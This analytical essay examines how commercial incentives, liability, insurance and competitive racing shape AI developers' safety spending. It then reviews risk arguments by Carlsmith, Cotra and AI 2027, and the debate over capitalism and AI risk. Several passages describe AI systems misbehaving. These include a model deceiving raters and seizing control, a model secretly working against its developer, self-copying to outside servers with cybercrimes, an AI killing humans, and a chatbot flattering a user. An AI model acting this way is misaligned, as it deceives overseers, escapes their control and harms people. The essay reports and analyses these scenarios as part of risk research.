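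A legal minimum has no effect if the firms already exceed it. If the minimum is above their current safety level, the firms raise that level to meet it, and the provider spends at least as much as before. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak safety rules could backfire, but Tsoy doesn't find this after including competition and bargaining. Very strict rules could still make the firms give up on AI, because the required safety training would cost them more than it saves.

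Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, neither safety nor anyone's profit changes, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. Adding new liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly shrinks the business, and safety spending may fall.

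Besides leaving out catastrophes, the model has a main measure of welfare that counts profits and what consumers gain from their purchases, but not the harm that everyday accidents do to them. An appendix adds this harm, but including it doesn't always justify more safety spending. Safer AI is cheaper for firms to use, so they sell more, and the extra sales bring some accidents however good the training is.

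The model leaves out people who buy nothing from these firms. In the opening example, they could bear most of the $1,000 billion. The finding that competing firms spend more on safety than their industry would like therefore applies only to the $40 billion that a company itself expects to lose.

### Making the developer pay

Liability could in principle move a company from the top of the table to the bottom. But bankruptcy limits what a company pays, as in the three-month example. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. In the example, a start-up with $10 billion in assets would spend nothing on safety, even if the law made it liable for the full $1,000 billion.

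One remedy is compulsory insurance, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies to AI developers. Insurance is meant to replace a loss too large for a start-up to pay with a regular bill it can afford. Trout works for a company that insures AI products but did not fund the research.

Suppose the law requires the start-up to buy $40 billion of cover. Without safety spending, the chance of an accident is 10%, so a fair premium is $4 billion. If the start-up spends $1 billion on safety, the chance falls to 5% and the premium to $2 billion. The spending saves more than it costs, so the start-up makes the same choice as a company with $40 billion of its own to lose.

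This works only if the insurer can tell how careful its customer is. If it charges $4 billion regardless, the start-up gains nothing from safety. A richer company that used to spend $1 billion on safety to protect its own money would also stop, because the insurer now pays for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Critics of relying on insurers add that some have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to complete checklists rather than prevent harm. In support of relying on insurers, Trout cites strong evidence from environmental liability that companies with limited assets take less care, and a study of drilling companies in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes.

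Whether large developers need this remedy depends on how much they could pay. Trout considers whether they could cover a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that a single company can insure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025 and could almost certainly have paid, while many start-ups plausibly couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both grown a great deal since, were harder to judge. They had little cash relative to such a bill, but might have raised more if the accident hadn't scared investors off.

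Trout had previously treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that it isn't. The conclusion is plausible for a $20 billion accident, but that figure comes from the limits of the insurance market and isn't an estimate of the damage AI could do. An accident costing $1,000 billion would exceed the net assets of even the four largest companies. By the formula above, a company with $400 billion to lose would still choose a fairly low risk of 1.6%, while one with $20 billion to lose would accept 7.1%. Insurance capped at $20 billion would cover only 2% of the damage.

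Trout thinks other problems reduce safety spending more, including the race for market share and overconfident founders. Safety research is also expensive to start and easy for rivals to learn from, so each developer would rather let another one pay for it. In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, a company that is more likely to fail from poor profits than from a lawsuit, such as a start-up that is losing money, takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest, because spending on care raises its risk of bankruptcy. A company that is more likely to fail from a lawsuit may take more care than is efficient, because an accident could also cost it all its future profits.

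An insurer that covered all the leading developers would benefit from preventing accidents at any of them, so it could fund research that no single developer would. Trout recommends a law that requires cover for catastrophes and encourages a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. Developers are unlikely to get such cover without a law, since existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

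### Losses that nobody could collect

Lawsuits and insurance payouts are no use if an accident kills everyone. Trout accepts that companies can't insure against extinction, but argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should also make extinction less likely if the two risks are correlated. For disasters that private insurers can't cover, Trout has proposed that governments charge developers a premium based on the risk they pose. This would in effect be a tax. Because developers would pay it in advance, it could influence them even if a disaster would leave nobody alive to make a claim.

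The economist James Miller argues that markets usually price in future losses but fail to do so for the risk of extinction from AI. Pricing in future losses gives owners a reason to prevent distant dangers, which companies are often accused of ignoring because managers keep their jobs for only a few years and answer for quarterly earnings. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, but investors learn that its plans carry a 10% chance of a ruinous lawsuit in ten years. Leaving interest aside, they will now pay only $450 billion for the company. The owners lose $50 billion at once, so they have a reason to change the plans even if they intend to sell their shares next year.

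Suppose that instead of the lawsuit, there is a 10% chance that the company's AI kills everyone. Selling the shares to buy a house or another company's shares wouldn't protect an investor, because those would be worthless to a dead owner too. A trader who bet on the disaster couldn't collect. The company should therefore still be worth about $500 billion relative to other assets, so its share price wouldn't warn its owners of the danger. People might save less if they expected to die, which could lower asset prices in general, but the dangerous company's shares wouldn't fall more than the rest.

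An investor who wants to stay alive could refuse to fund the company, but this barely changes the risk if other people are willing to buy the shares. A founder who controls the company, however, could make a decision that changes whether everyone lives. Even a selfish founder would therefore have a strong reason for caution, unless they believed that a rival would build the same system anyway.

### When safety sells

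Spending on safety can bring in customers as well as prevent losses. Trout points out that banks are slow to use AI for their core work because models still produce made-up information, so a developer that solved this problem would gain a big competitive advantage. Business customers may also pay for reassurance about risks that they can't judge themselves. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, and insurers have started to sell cover for errors by AI products.

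A developer can also sell a risky model only to customers it has vetted, which preserves some of the revenue while making misuse less likely. Anthropic's share price rose after it announced its delays, which suggests that investors don't necessarily object to restraint.

Lawsuits can also make safeguards worthwhile. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company. The timing suggests the lawsuit mattered, though bad publicity and political pressure may have too. In an earlier case, which Trout cites, Air Canada lost a dispute over a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. The airline had to pay rather than the company that supplied the technology, as in Tsoy's model.

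In most of these examples, the person at risk is a customer or someone close to one. A catastrophe would mostly hurt people who have no dealings with the developer, and protection for them is much harder to sell. In the opening example, an extra $8 billion of safety spending cuts the average damage by $40 billion, or $5 for each of the world's 8 billion people. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If 700 million users each paid the developer $5 for their own share of the benefit, it would collect $3.5 billion, not enough to cover the $8 billion cost. In practice it would collect far less, because customers get the protection whether they pay for it or not.

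Selective release, in which a company vets its customers, protects outsiders from misuse, but it can't prevent an accident that happens before release. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

Developers spend money on reducing some catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Few customers would pay extra for these safeguards, so customer demand probably doesn't explain them. The companies may have feared lawsuits, regulation or a public outcry, which would fit a model of pure profit-seeking if L is large enough. Or their staff may not have wanted to help anyone build a weapon, which wouldn't fit that model.

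Trout thinks developers still neglect such risks, and points to reports that they rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release. OpenAI also disbanded the team it had set up to work on controlling AI more capable than humans. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said safety research should have a higher priority. The survey is weaker evidence because it shows what researchers want rather than what companies spend.

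A shared reputation could give developers a commercial reason to prevent catastrophes. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American reactor owners realised that a disaster at one plant would damage them all. They set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and their jointly owned insurer now uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry regulating itself. But the owners acted only after an accident, and a federal regulator could take away a careless operator's licence.

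## Incentives as premises in written risk arguments and scenarios

Written arguments that AI could be catastrophic usually take developers' behaviour as a premise and focus on what the technology would do next. How much of the conclusion depends on that premise varies widely between texts.

### The incentive to build

*Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, splits its argument into six premises, which makes it easy to check. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

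Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" argues from six premises about APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. It gives a 65% chance that such systems will be possible and affordable to build by 2070, and an 80% chance that "there will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems". The other four premises are that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, that some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage, that this will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

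Multiplying all six probabilities gives about 5%. If the probability of the incentive premise falls from 80% to 40%, the result halves to about 2.5%, and if strong incentives are certain, it rises only to about 6%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and halving the premise's probability would halve that figure as well. This arithmetic holds the other probabilities fixed, which may be wrong. If most developers avoided APS systems because of the danger, the few who still built them might be unusually careless, which would make the later premises more likely.

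Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a later version of the same report, compares APS systems to tables made of flammable wood. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he says, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns. He assumes strong incentives to automate powerful tasks and argues only about whether automation will lead to systems that plan.

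"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, argues that developers will probably have strong incentives to build APS systems, which combine advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith's main reason is that planning is useful. Selling a product or running an experiment involves choosing actions for their results, and a system that can't do this is limited. Training one general planner may also cost less than automating tasks one by one, and planning may emerge in a sophisticated system without anyone intending it. He acknowledges that translating languages or classifying proteins doesn't seem to need planning, that specialised systems may do most jobs, and that the danger could deter developers. He would find it very reassuring if APS systems turned out not to be especially useful. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry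 out tasks, so the claim that planning is useful looks stronger than it did in 2021.

Carlsmith's premise about incentives to build doesn't cover how much a developer will spend on safety, since a cautious company and a reckless one could both have strong incentives to build. He treats competition and externalities separately, as reasons someone might deploy a system they should have held back. Someone who doubts that commercial pressure is strong should therefore lower at least two of Carlsmith's probabilities. Halving both would cut his estimate from 5% to a little over 1%.

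### The assumption that nobody stops in time

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) assumes that a developer with strong incentives to build powerful models won't stop before one becomes dangerous. Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model, Alex, on many kinds of difficult tasks and rewards it partly according to human ratings of its work. She assumes that this method keeps working until Alex can do advanced scientific research by itself.

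Cotra also makes two assumptions about companies. The "racing forward" assumption is that they will "aggressively attempt" to build the strongest models possible, and won't stop before a model could defeat all of humanity. The "naive safety effort" assumption is that they will work hard on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious steps against an AI takeover. If all three assumptions hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not.

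She argues that human raters make mistakes, so Alex can sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. In the laboratory this does limited damage. Later, many copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow, and the best way to secure rewards, or achieve almost any other goal, is to take control. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, Alex may just learn to be more patient.

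If Magma weren't racing forward, it might stop at a model too weak to take over. Alex could still deceive its raters, but the deception wouldn't end in catastrophe. If Magma's safety effort weren't naive, Alex would be just as powerful, but Magma might respond to the failed attempt by withdrawing the model instead of training it further. It would no longer follow that a takeover is more likely than not, but Alex might still be unsafe, because better precautions might also fail.

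Cotra says she makes these assumptions about companies as a starting point for discussion, not because she believes them. "More likely than not" therefore describes the chance of takeover if the assumptions hold, not her overall forecast. For example, if there were a 40% chance that all three assumptions held, and a 60% chance of takeover if they did, the probability of takeover by this route would be 24%.

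Cotra gives reasons to take the assumptions seriously. A company can't easily sell a model that produces prejudiced remarks or deletes a customer's code, so it has to fix such faults. Those fixes may make the model safe enough to sell without reducing the risk of a takeover. Similarly, the profit-seeking firm discussed earlier protects its customers better than it protects everyone else. Cotra adds that many researchers and executives didn't seem to think a takeover was likely in her scenario, so a company could care sincerely about ethics and still neglect the risk.

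Cotra was less optimistic than the many safety researchers who hoped that developers would advance to the edge of danger and then pause. She expected that someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race ahead and that everyone else would feel pressure to get there first, though she thought coordination was possible with a lot of preparation. Developers paused some work in 2026, but a pause of a few weeks still fits her definition of racing forward if the company goes on to build the dangerous model.

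### From rivalry to a committee vote

Magma has no named rivals, investors or regulators. AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes many more actors. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is three to nine months ahead of its domestic competitors, and China's DeepCent is about six months behind it in 2026. OpenBrain wants to beat them all, so it concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. It releases its Agent-1 model after competitors catch up with the previous one. It withholds the stronger Agent-2, mainly to use it for its own research, but presents this as responsible.

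In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2, an AI model built by the fictional American company OpenBrain, in February 2027. The US President has already considered nationalising OpenBrain, but advisers from the technology industry talked him out of it. After the theft, the government tightens security but leaves the company in charge of development. Trailing American companies, which can no longer compete, ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain has the President's support. Officials know that AI is unpopular, but believe that they will lose catastrophically to China if they stop. When China shows interest in an arms control treaty, American diplomats don't pursue it.

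In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. The team wants to shelve the model. The company's leaders are interested in doing so, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower then leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the public is furious. The White House, which also fears job losses and an overly powerful private company, creates an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training at almost full speed.

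The story splits at this point. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, because of public pressure and its members' fear that Agent-4 has goals its makers didn't intend. In the other, the race continues and an AI eventually kills all humans with a bioweapon.

Investors supply money in this story but have no visible influence over OpenBrain. Its computing costs $40 billion in 2026 and its revenue is $35 billion, so it presumably depends on outside capital, yet no investor threatens to withhold it. This is a large omission for anyone who thinks a company's owners determine what it does. Customers also buy whatever OpenBrain releases, without demanding more safety as a condition.

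OpenBrain's employees have more influence than workers elsewhere. One of them leaks the memo, and their protests stop the White House from replacing the chief executive. The company had already sidelined or fired some people who sympathised with AI safety, fearing they would become whistleblowers. Outside the company, ten thousand people join a protest in Washington in 2026, and the government later responds to public anger with job training and unemployment insurance.

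Voters influence events mostly in October, when public pressure after the leak helps to produce the vote to slow down. Earlier, in July, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and only 25% approve, but the company carries on. During the presidential primaries in March 2028, most people want AI development to stop, but every candidate promises some mixture of safety and winning the race with China. By November, after a treaty with China, the public is more optimistic and the vice president wins the election, but the unelected committee still controls the AI.

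In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the US government ends the competition between American companies but not the rivalry with China. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to shut down the five leading American rivals' projects and transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's computing power for AI rises from 20% to 50%. In December 2027 China wants both countries to slow down, but neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither is convinced that inspections would catch cheating. The rivalry eases only when superintelligent AIs on both sides negotiate a treaty in July 2028.

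Two changed votes would have reversed the committee's decision. The writers chose that margin rather than deriving it from a model. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, then added the other ending to show a more hopeful path. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Such exercises can reveal moves that a writer would miss, but the players don't risk their money or political careers on their decisions, as real executives and officials do.

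The scenario is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. The strongest argument against stopping Agent-4 is that DeepCent is only two months behind, and that argument would mostly disappear if the gap were two years. AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), shortens the gap. It gives OpenBrain two strong rivals that are only one month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead by early 2026. In the formal race game, cutting a lead from three months to one can reduce the leader's safety by two thirds.

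### Why many safety advocates worked with developers

In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander, who later rewrote the text of AI 2027 to make it more engaging, asked why people who feared AI didn't campaign against AI companies the way environmentalists campaign against oil companies. His essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why most people who feared AI preferred an alliance with the companies.

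Alexander's main argument depends on developers having different motives. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about AI's dangers, and they employed safety researchers. A campaign to shame developers would work best on the companies whose people were most capable of feeling shame. If those companies slowed down, less careful ones such as Facebook would take the lead. Alexander asks whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He made up the dates, and says a thirty-year delay might be long enough to change the answer.

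The alliance also had practical benefits. Companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work and might one day switch to it, but open hostility could have changed that. Companies might also agree to temporary measures, such as a shared policy on publishing dangerous results. Alexander would even have accepted rules that let only three large companies do the most advanced research, slowly and carefully. He disliked the idea because it would let those companies use the government to crush competitors, but he thought it might be worth it.

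This reasoning assumes that Facebook would arrive in 2044 whatever OpenAI did. If followers advance partly by copying leaders, slowing OpenAI would also slow Facebook, and the campaign would gain more time than Alexander's dates suggest. He also hoped that a careful company with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a lead and a safety team, but it uses most of the lead to go faster because it fears China.

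### Whether racing pays

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), replied to Alexander and others who thought that slowing down was hopeless. She thinks people exaggerate the economic forces behind technology. US regulators banned human trials of a vaccine against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have, without an explicit agreement, held back from human cloning and from genetically modifying people, even though she thinks these could make a country more competitive. These examples show that restraint is common. They are weaker evidence about a technology that governments expect to decide wars, though Grace's examples also include nuclear and biological weapons.

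She then questions whether AI is an arms race at all. In her model of an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs a player one unit, and a player with more weapons takes the other's ten units. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does. But if building AI were certain to destroy everything, a player who expected the rival to build would have no reason to build too, because it would lose the one unit and die anyway.

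Between these extremes, Grace supposes a 50% chance that everyone loses ten units if anyone builds. If the players survive, the arms race payoffs apply. The table shows a player's average gain or loss.

| | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player doesn't build | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player's best choice is now to copy the other, which makes this a coordination game. If they trusted each other, both could hold back without a treaty.

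The result depends on how likely disaster is and how bad it would be compared with winning. The next table shows the best choice at each probability of disaster, with Grace's other assumptions unchanged.

| Loss to each player in a disaster | Always build | Copy the rival | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | Below 45% | 45% to 90% | Above 90% |
| 100 units | Below 8% | 8% to 90% | Above 90% |
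| 1,000 units | Below 1% | 1% to 90% | Above 90% |

Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. With her original loss of ten units, those odds would produce an ordinary arms race. She points out that the real loss from extinction would be much larger relative to the cost of building. With a loss of 100 units, 5% and 10% fall on opposite sides of the boundary of an arms race. Disagreement about whether builders are in an arms race is therefore partly about what they care about. A builder who would risk almost anything to win is in an arms race at odds that would make a more cautious one wait. The upper limit stays at 90% because holding back doesn't prevent the disaster once a rival builds.

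Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival puts no effort into safety, and full caution would reduce the other side's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. That side should still choose full caution, because half of its safety work also protects the rival's AI. But the rival might ignore this work, which would remove the benefit. Grace doesn't think her models are very good, and claims only that it is far from obvious whether to go faster or slower.

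As for the alliance, Grace rejects the idea that asking for caution would betray AI researchers, since most of them presumably don't want to destroy the world. If companies withdrew their cooperation, she would call that punishment, not a response to betrayal. This answers the moral objection but not Alexander's practical one, because safety teams could still lose money and access. Her better reply is that people outside the AI safety community have less to lose and could campaign instead. On China, she notes that if only fear of China stops the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down.

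Since then, developers have talked about racing more openly. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that they say they are racing and behave as if they are, but denies that going fast is clearly good for them, even if they are selfish. If she is right, Cotra's racing assumption could correctly predict what developers do because they have misjudged their own interests. Evidence about the danger might then change their behaviour even if their payoffs stayed the same.

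Kokotajlo's team also rejects the idea that racing is inevitable. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team recommends that the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each could verify. In the team's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, such a deal delays superintelligence until 2040 and leaves about a decade to make it safe. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, distrust prevents a deal until both countries already have superintelligence. Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about everything except their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that outsiders can check their work. The leading company would have the most reason to object, because its rivals could read its research too.

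## The dispute over whether AI safety leaves out capitalism

Grace and Kokotajlo's team ask whether rival developers and governments could agree to slow down. Other critics ask why a few privately owned companies are making the decision at all. They accuse AI safety writers of never mentioning commercial pressure, treating it as unchangeable, or reducing it to a race, which leaves out owners, investors, workers and the unequal power between them. Critics often fail to separate these three charges, though a writer can deserve one without deserving the others.

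### Two versions of Ted Chiang's claim

Chiang's remark about fears of capitalism comes from a New York Times interview with Ezra Klein, which Locus' *Blinks* (2021) listed that March. He had published a harsher version in BuzzFeed in December 2017, titled *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, according to New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022). Elon Musk had warned that an AI given the harmless task of picking strawberries could become dangerous as it redesigned itself. Chiang replied that this single-minded machine resembled the companies that Musk and his peers ran, and that technology billionaires had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He also found it ironic that people wanted to make future AI friendly when society had never aligned Facebook or Amazon with the public good. His explanation, quoted in a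 comment on Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang*, was that friendly AI is "simply more fun to think about than the problem of industry regulation".

Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He accepts that companies resemble a superintelligent AI in one way. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a superintelligent AI might likewise understand human values and ignore them. He denies that the likeness makes the AI any less dangerous. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he says, but nobody concludes that fusion plants are impossible. He also denies that the fear of AI began with billionaires, and traces it to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who, as far as Alexander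 knew, was then living in Chicago.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One, komponisto, read Chiang as saying that capitalism is dangerous in the way billionaires think AI is, a claim that doesn't imply AI is safe. Another, yodelyak, added that companies that care mainly about money are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so Chiang's worry is part of the AI problem. But Chiang also doubted that superintelligence was a danger, calling it so poorly defined that one could imagine it as almost anything, including a harmless mathematician.

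Chiang made a more careful argument in a 2021 interview, which the blog Kottke excerpts at length in *Ted Chiang*. He asks listeners to imagine that the whole world ran like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thinks people would then worry much less about new technology, because they mostly fear that companies will use it to cut jobs and raise profits, though he doesn't claim that every technology would become benign. He wants people to judge a technology on its merits, which he thinks they can't do while they assume that capitalism will always exist.

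Chiang's Denmark example works well for unemployment. But Klein had asked him whether people should fear superintelligent AI that copies itself, according to University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. A welfare state wouldn't protect Danes from an AI takeover or an engineered virus. Chiang's claim that most fears about AI are about capitalism therefore also depends on his separate view that runaway self-improvement is implausible, which he defended in the New Yorker the same month. Denmark also has shareholders and competing companies, so his example supports redistribution within capitalism, not an alternative to it.

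### From capitalism to particular incentives

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously and criticises the left for ignoring it. He argues that companies collect the gains from powerful AI while everyone else bears much of the risk, which is the market failure described earlier. He sums up the conflict as capitalism versus humanity.

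Lovely's evidence includes Google's response when Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. Google declared a "code red" and hurried out its chatbot Bard, although employees had internally called it "a pathological liar". A Google researcher told Lovely that large companies were in such a rush for market share that they saw safety as a distraction. Lovely also compares the $600 billion that companies invested in AI between 2020 and 2022 with an estimate that only 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022. The comparison is rough, because it sets dollars against people and the investment covers every kind of AI.

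Lovely also argues that the prize is so large because an AI that could do any job would work without rest, and its owner would pay for computing instead of wages. The race game sets the prize at 1, so it can't represent the possibility that the winner's gain might be millions of other people's lost income.

The publisher Tim O'Reilly (2024) argues in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* that anyone can predict some of what a company will do to profit from a technology, even though experts are bad at predicting what the technology will do. His example is Amazon, whose search results originally helped customers find the best products. As growth slowed, the company filled the top of the page with advertisements, and customers kept clicking there out of habit. O'Reilly and his colleagues found that the most-clicked advertised products were on average 17% more expensive and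 that Amazon's own algorithms ranked them 33% lower. Amazon replied that the research overstates what its limited data can show.

If O'Reilly is right, a company's incentives can get worse while its stated mission stays the same. This usefully corrects the models in earlier sections, which give a developer one fixed set of payoffs. It suggests that a developer's good behaviour while investors are paying for growth is weak evidence of how it will behave when they want profits. But Amazon's case involves overcharging shoppers, and a company willing to do that may not be willing to risk killing them.

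In an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders try to separate AI's technological problems, such as mixing up facts, from questions about incentives under capitalism, such as whether AI's benefits reach most people and who pays for its electricity. In their example, the same AI assistant for doctors could give each doctor more time with patients, or managers could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four.

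Some AI risks are hard to classify as either technological problems or problems of incentives. Sanders and Schneier count flattery as a technological problem, but they also say that developers choose to train models that please users, which is a commercial decision. Catastrophic risk, which they don't discuss, also involves both kinds of problem. A model that its developer can't control is a technological problem, and releasing it anyway is probably a problem of incentives.

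### Whether safety writers mention commercial pressure

O'Reilly warns that people miss bad incentives when they look only at what models can do. In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute similarly complains that attention goes to "the moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds" while a handful of companies dominate the market.

The charge that AI safety leaves out capitalism is wrong about the best-known writing on AI risk. Askell, Carlsmith and Bengio all include competition in their arguments. Lovely's article is good evidence against the charge, because he quotes safety advocates to support his case. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told an interviewer that AI development is largely driven by "cutting corners on safety" and that good intentions hardly matter under intense competition.

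Chiang's charge was fairer when he made it in 2017. Armstrong's race game already existed, but it didn't include customers, investors or wages. Even now, these examples can't show how common discussion of economic incentives is across the field, because most are about incentives or the whole case for AI risk. A technical paper on detecting deception may not mention revenue, though it isn't obvious that it should.

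### Commercial pressure as a fixed background

In the 2025 post *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody argues that capitalism makes disaster inevitable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can reason about as well as a person across all subjects. A. Nobody's reasoning is that safeguards make AGI less competitive, so reckless companies beat careful ones, and that governments can't stop the race because each expects the others to continue in secret. The author wrote the post with help from ChatGPT, which flatteringly called the case one of the strongest it had seen.

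Two readers disagreed about how original this view was. One agreed that people rarely discuss how capitalism contributes to the danger. The other, replying to A. Nobody's complaint about a cold reception on LessWrong, said the view was already mainstream there. This reader hadn't read the essay, but thought most people on the site silently assumed that capitalism would get AGI built. The reader suggested that they didn't dwell on it because nobody can get rid of capitalism, so dwelling on it would achieve nothing.

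Two comments are too few to show what a community thinks, but both could be true, since people rarely discuss what they all take for granted. If the second reader is right, LessWrong is a fair example of what Chiang complained about.

Forecasters have a good reason to treat the economic system as fixed. They have to hold something fixed, and the economic system is a sensible choice if dangerous AI may arrive within a few years. Cotra's assumption that companies race forward is an example. Some safety advocates also have a tactical reason to leave capitalism out. In one discussion, a writer proposed telling left-leaning students that AI developers are gambling with humanity's fate for profit, and another participant replied that it was risky to tie AI safety to one side of an ideological conflict.

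The political risk may be smaller than that participant feared. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Lovely's 2026 book *Obsolete* describes alliances that cross party lines, such as Musk and a large trade union on one side and the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen on the other.

The forecaster's defence fails if "capitalism" means particular rules, because governments often change those within a few years. Many safety writers want to change them. Trout wants compulsory insurance, and Bova and his co-authors want the winner to give away part of its profits. They leave private ownership in place, but so does most of what Sanders and Schneier propose, including stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on profits. Only their praise for the Swiss public model Apertus points to a different kind of owner. The two sides therefore differ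 less in practice than Chiang's remark suggests, and they differ over which rules to change first.

Sanders and Schneier disagree with many safety advocates about speed. They say the goal should be to steer AI towards public benefit, not to slow it down, and they think China's success with models that anyone can download makes pledges to hold back futile. That priority is reasonable if the main harm is an unfair distribution of gains, but having time to test a model matters more if it might kill the people it is meant to benefit.

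### Owners, investors and workers

The best-supported complaint is that safety analyses reduce capitalism to a race. In Armstrong's game, each team is a single player, and even in AI 2027, investors have no visible influence.

Lovely's reporting suggests that this misses the pressure investors put on AI companies. An employee of a leading developer told him that the heads of these companies mostly believe AI will make money unnecessary, so they pursue profit mainly to raise funds. The investors who provide those funds then press for profit. On this account, the pressure could continue even if every rival closed.

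DeepMind is a clearer case because it doesn't depend on an unnamed employee's reading of other people's motives. Its founders grew worried about what Google, its owner, would do with their inventions, and they tried to break away in 2017. Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. Lovely takes this account from the New York Times. A model of rival teams leaves out this kind of bargaining over control between an owner and its employees.

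A company can be divided over its priorities as well as its ownership. In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, Nathan J. Robinson interviewed Lovely about OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, which the company later disbanded. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but according to a report that Lovely cites, the team never received the full share. One of its leaders complained on leaving that safety had taken second place to products. An outsider who treated OpenAI as one player might have thought the promise showed what the whole company wanted, when it was closer to what one part wanted.

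Workers are missing from most of the formal models too. Matthew Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, thinks AI could do lasting political damage without malfunctioning. He represents plaintiffs in lawsuits against AI companies, so he isn't a neutral observer. He borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who studied a machine for harvesting tomatoes. The machine did what its buyers wanted, but only wealthy growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, with the loss of some 32,000 jobs.

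Butterick fears that people who lose their economic value will also lose their political influence. He points out that income and payroll taxes supplied 84% of US government revenue in 2023, so mass unemployment would cut the government's income just as more people needed its help. Butterick considers extinction a remote possibility, but his argument has some bearing on catastrophic risk, because a government that relied on a few AI companies rather than workers for revenue would find it hard to shut one of those companies down.

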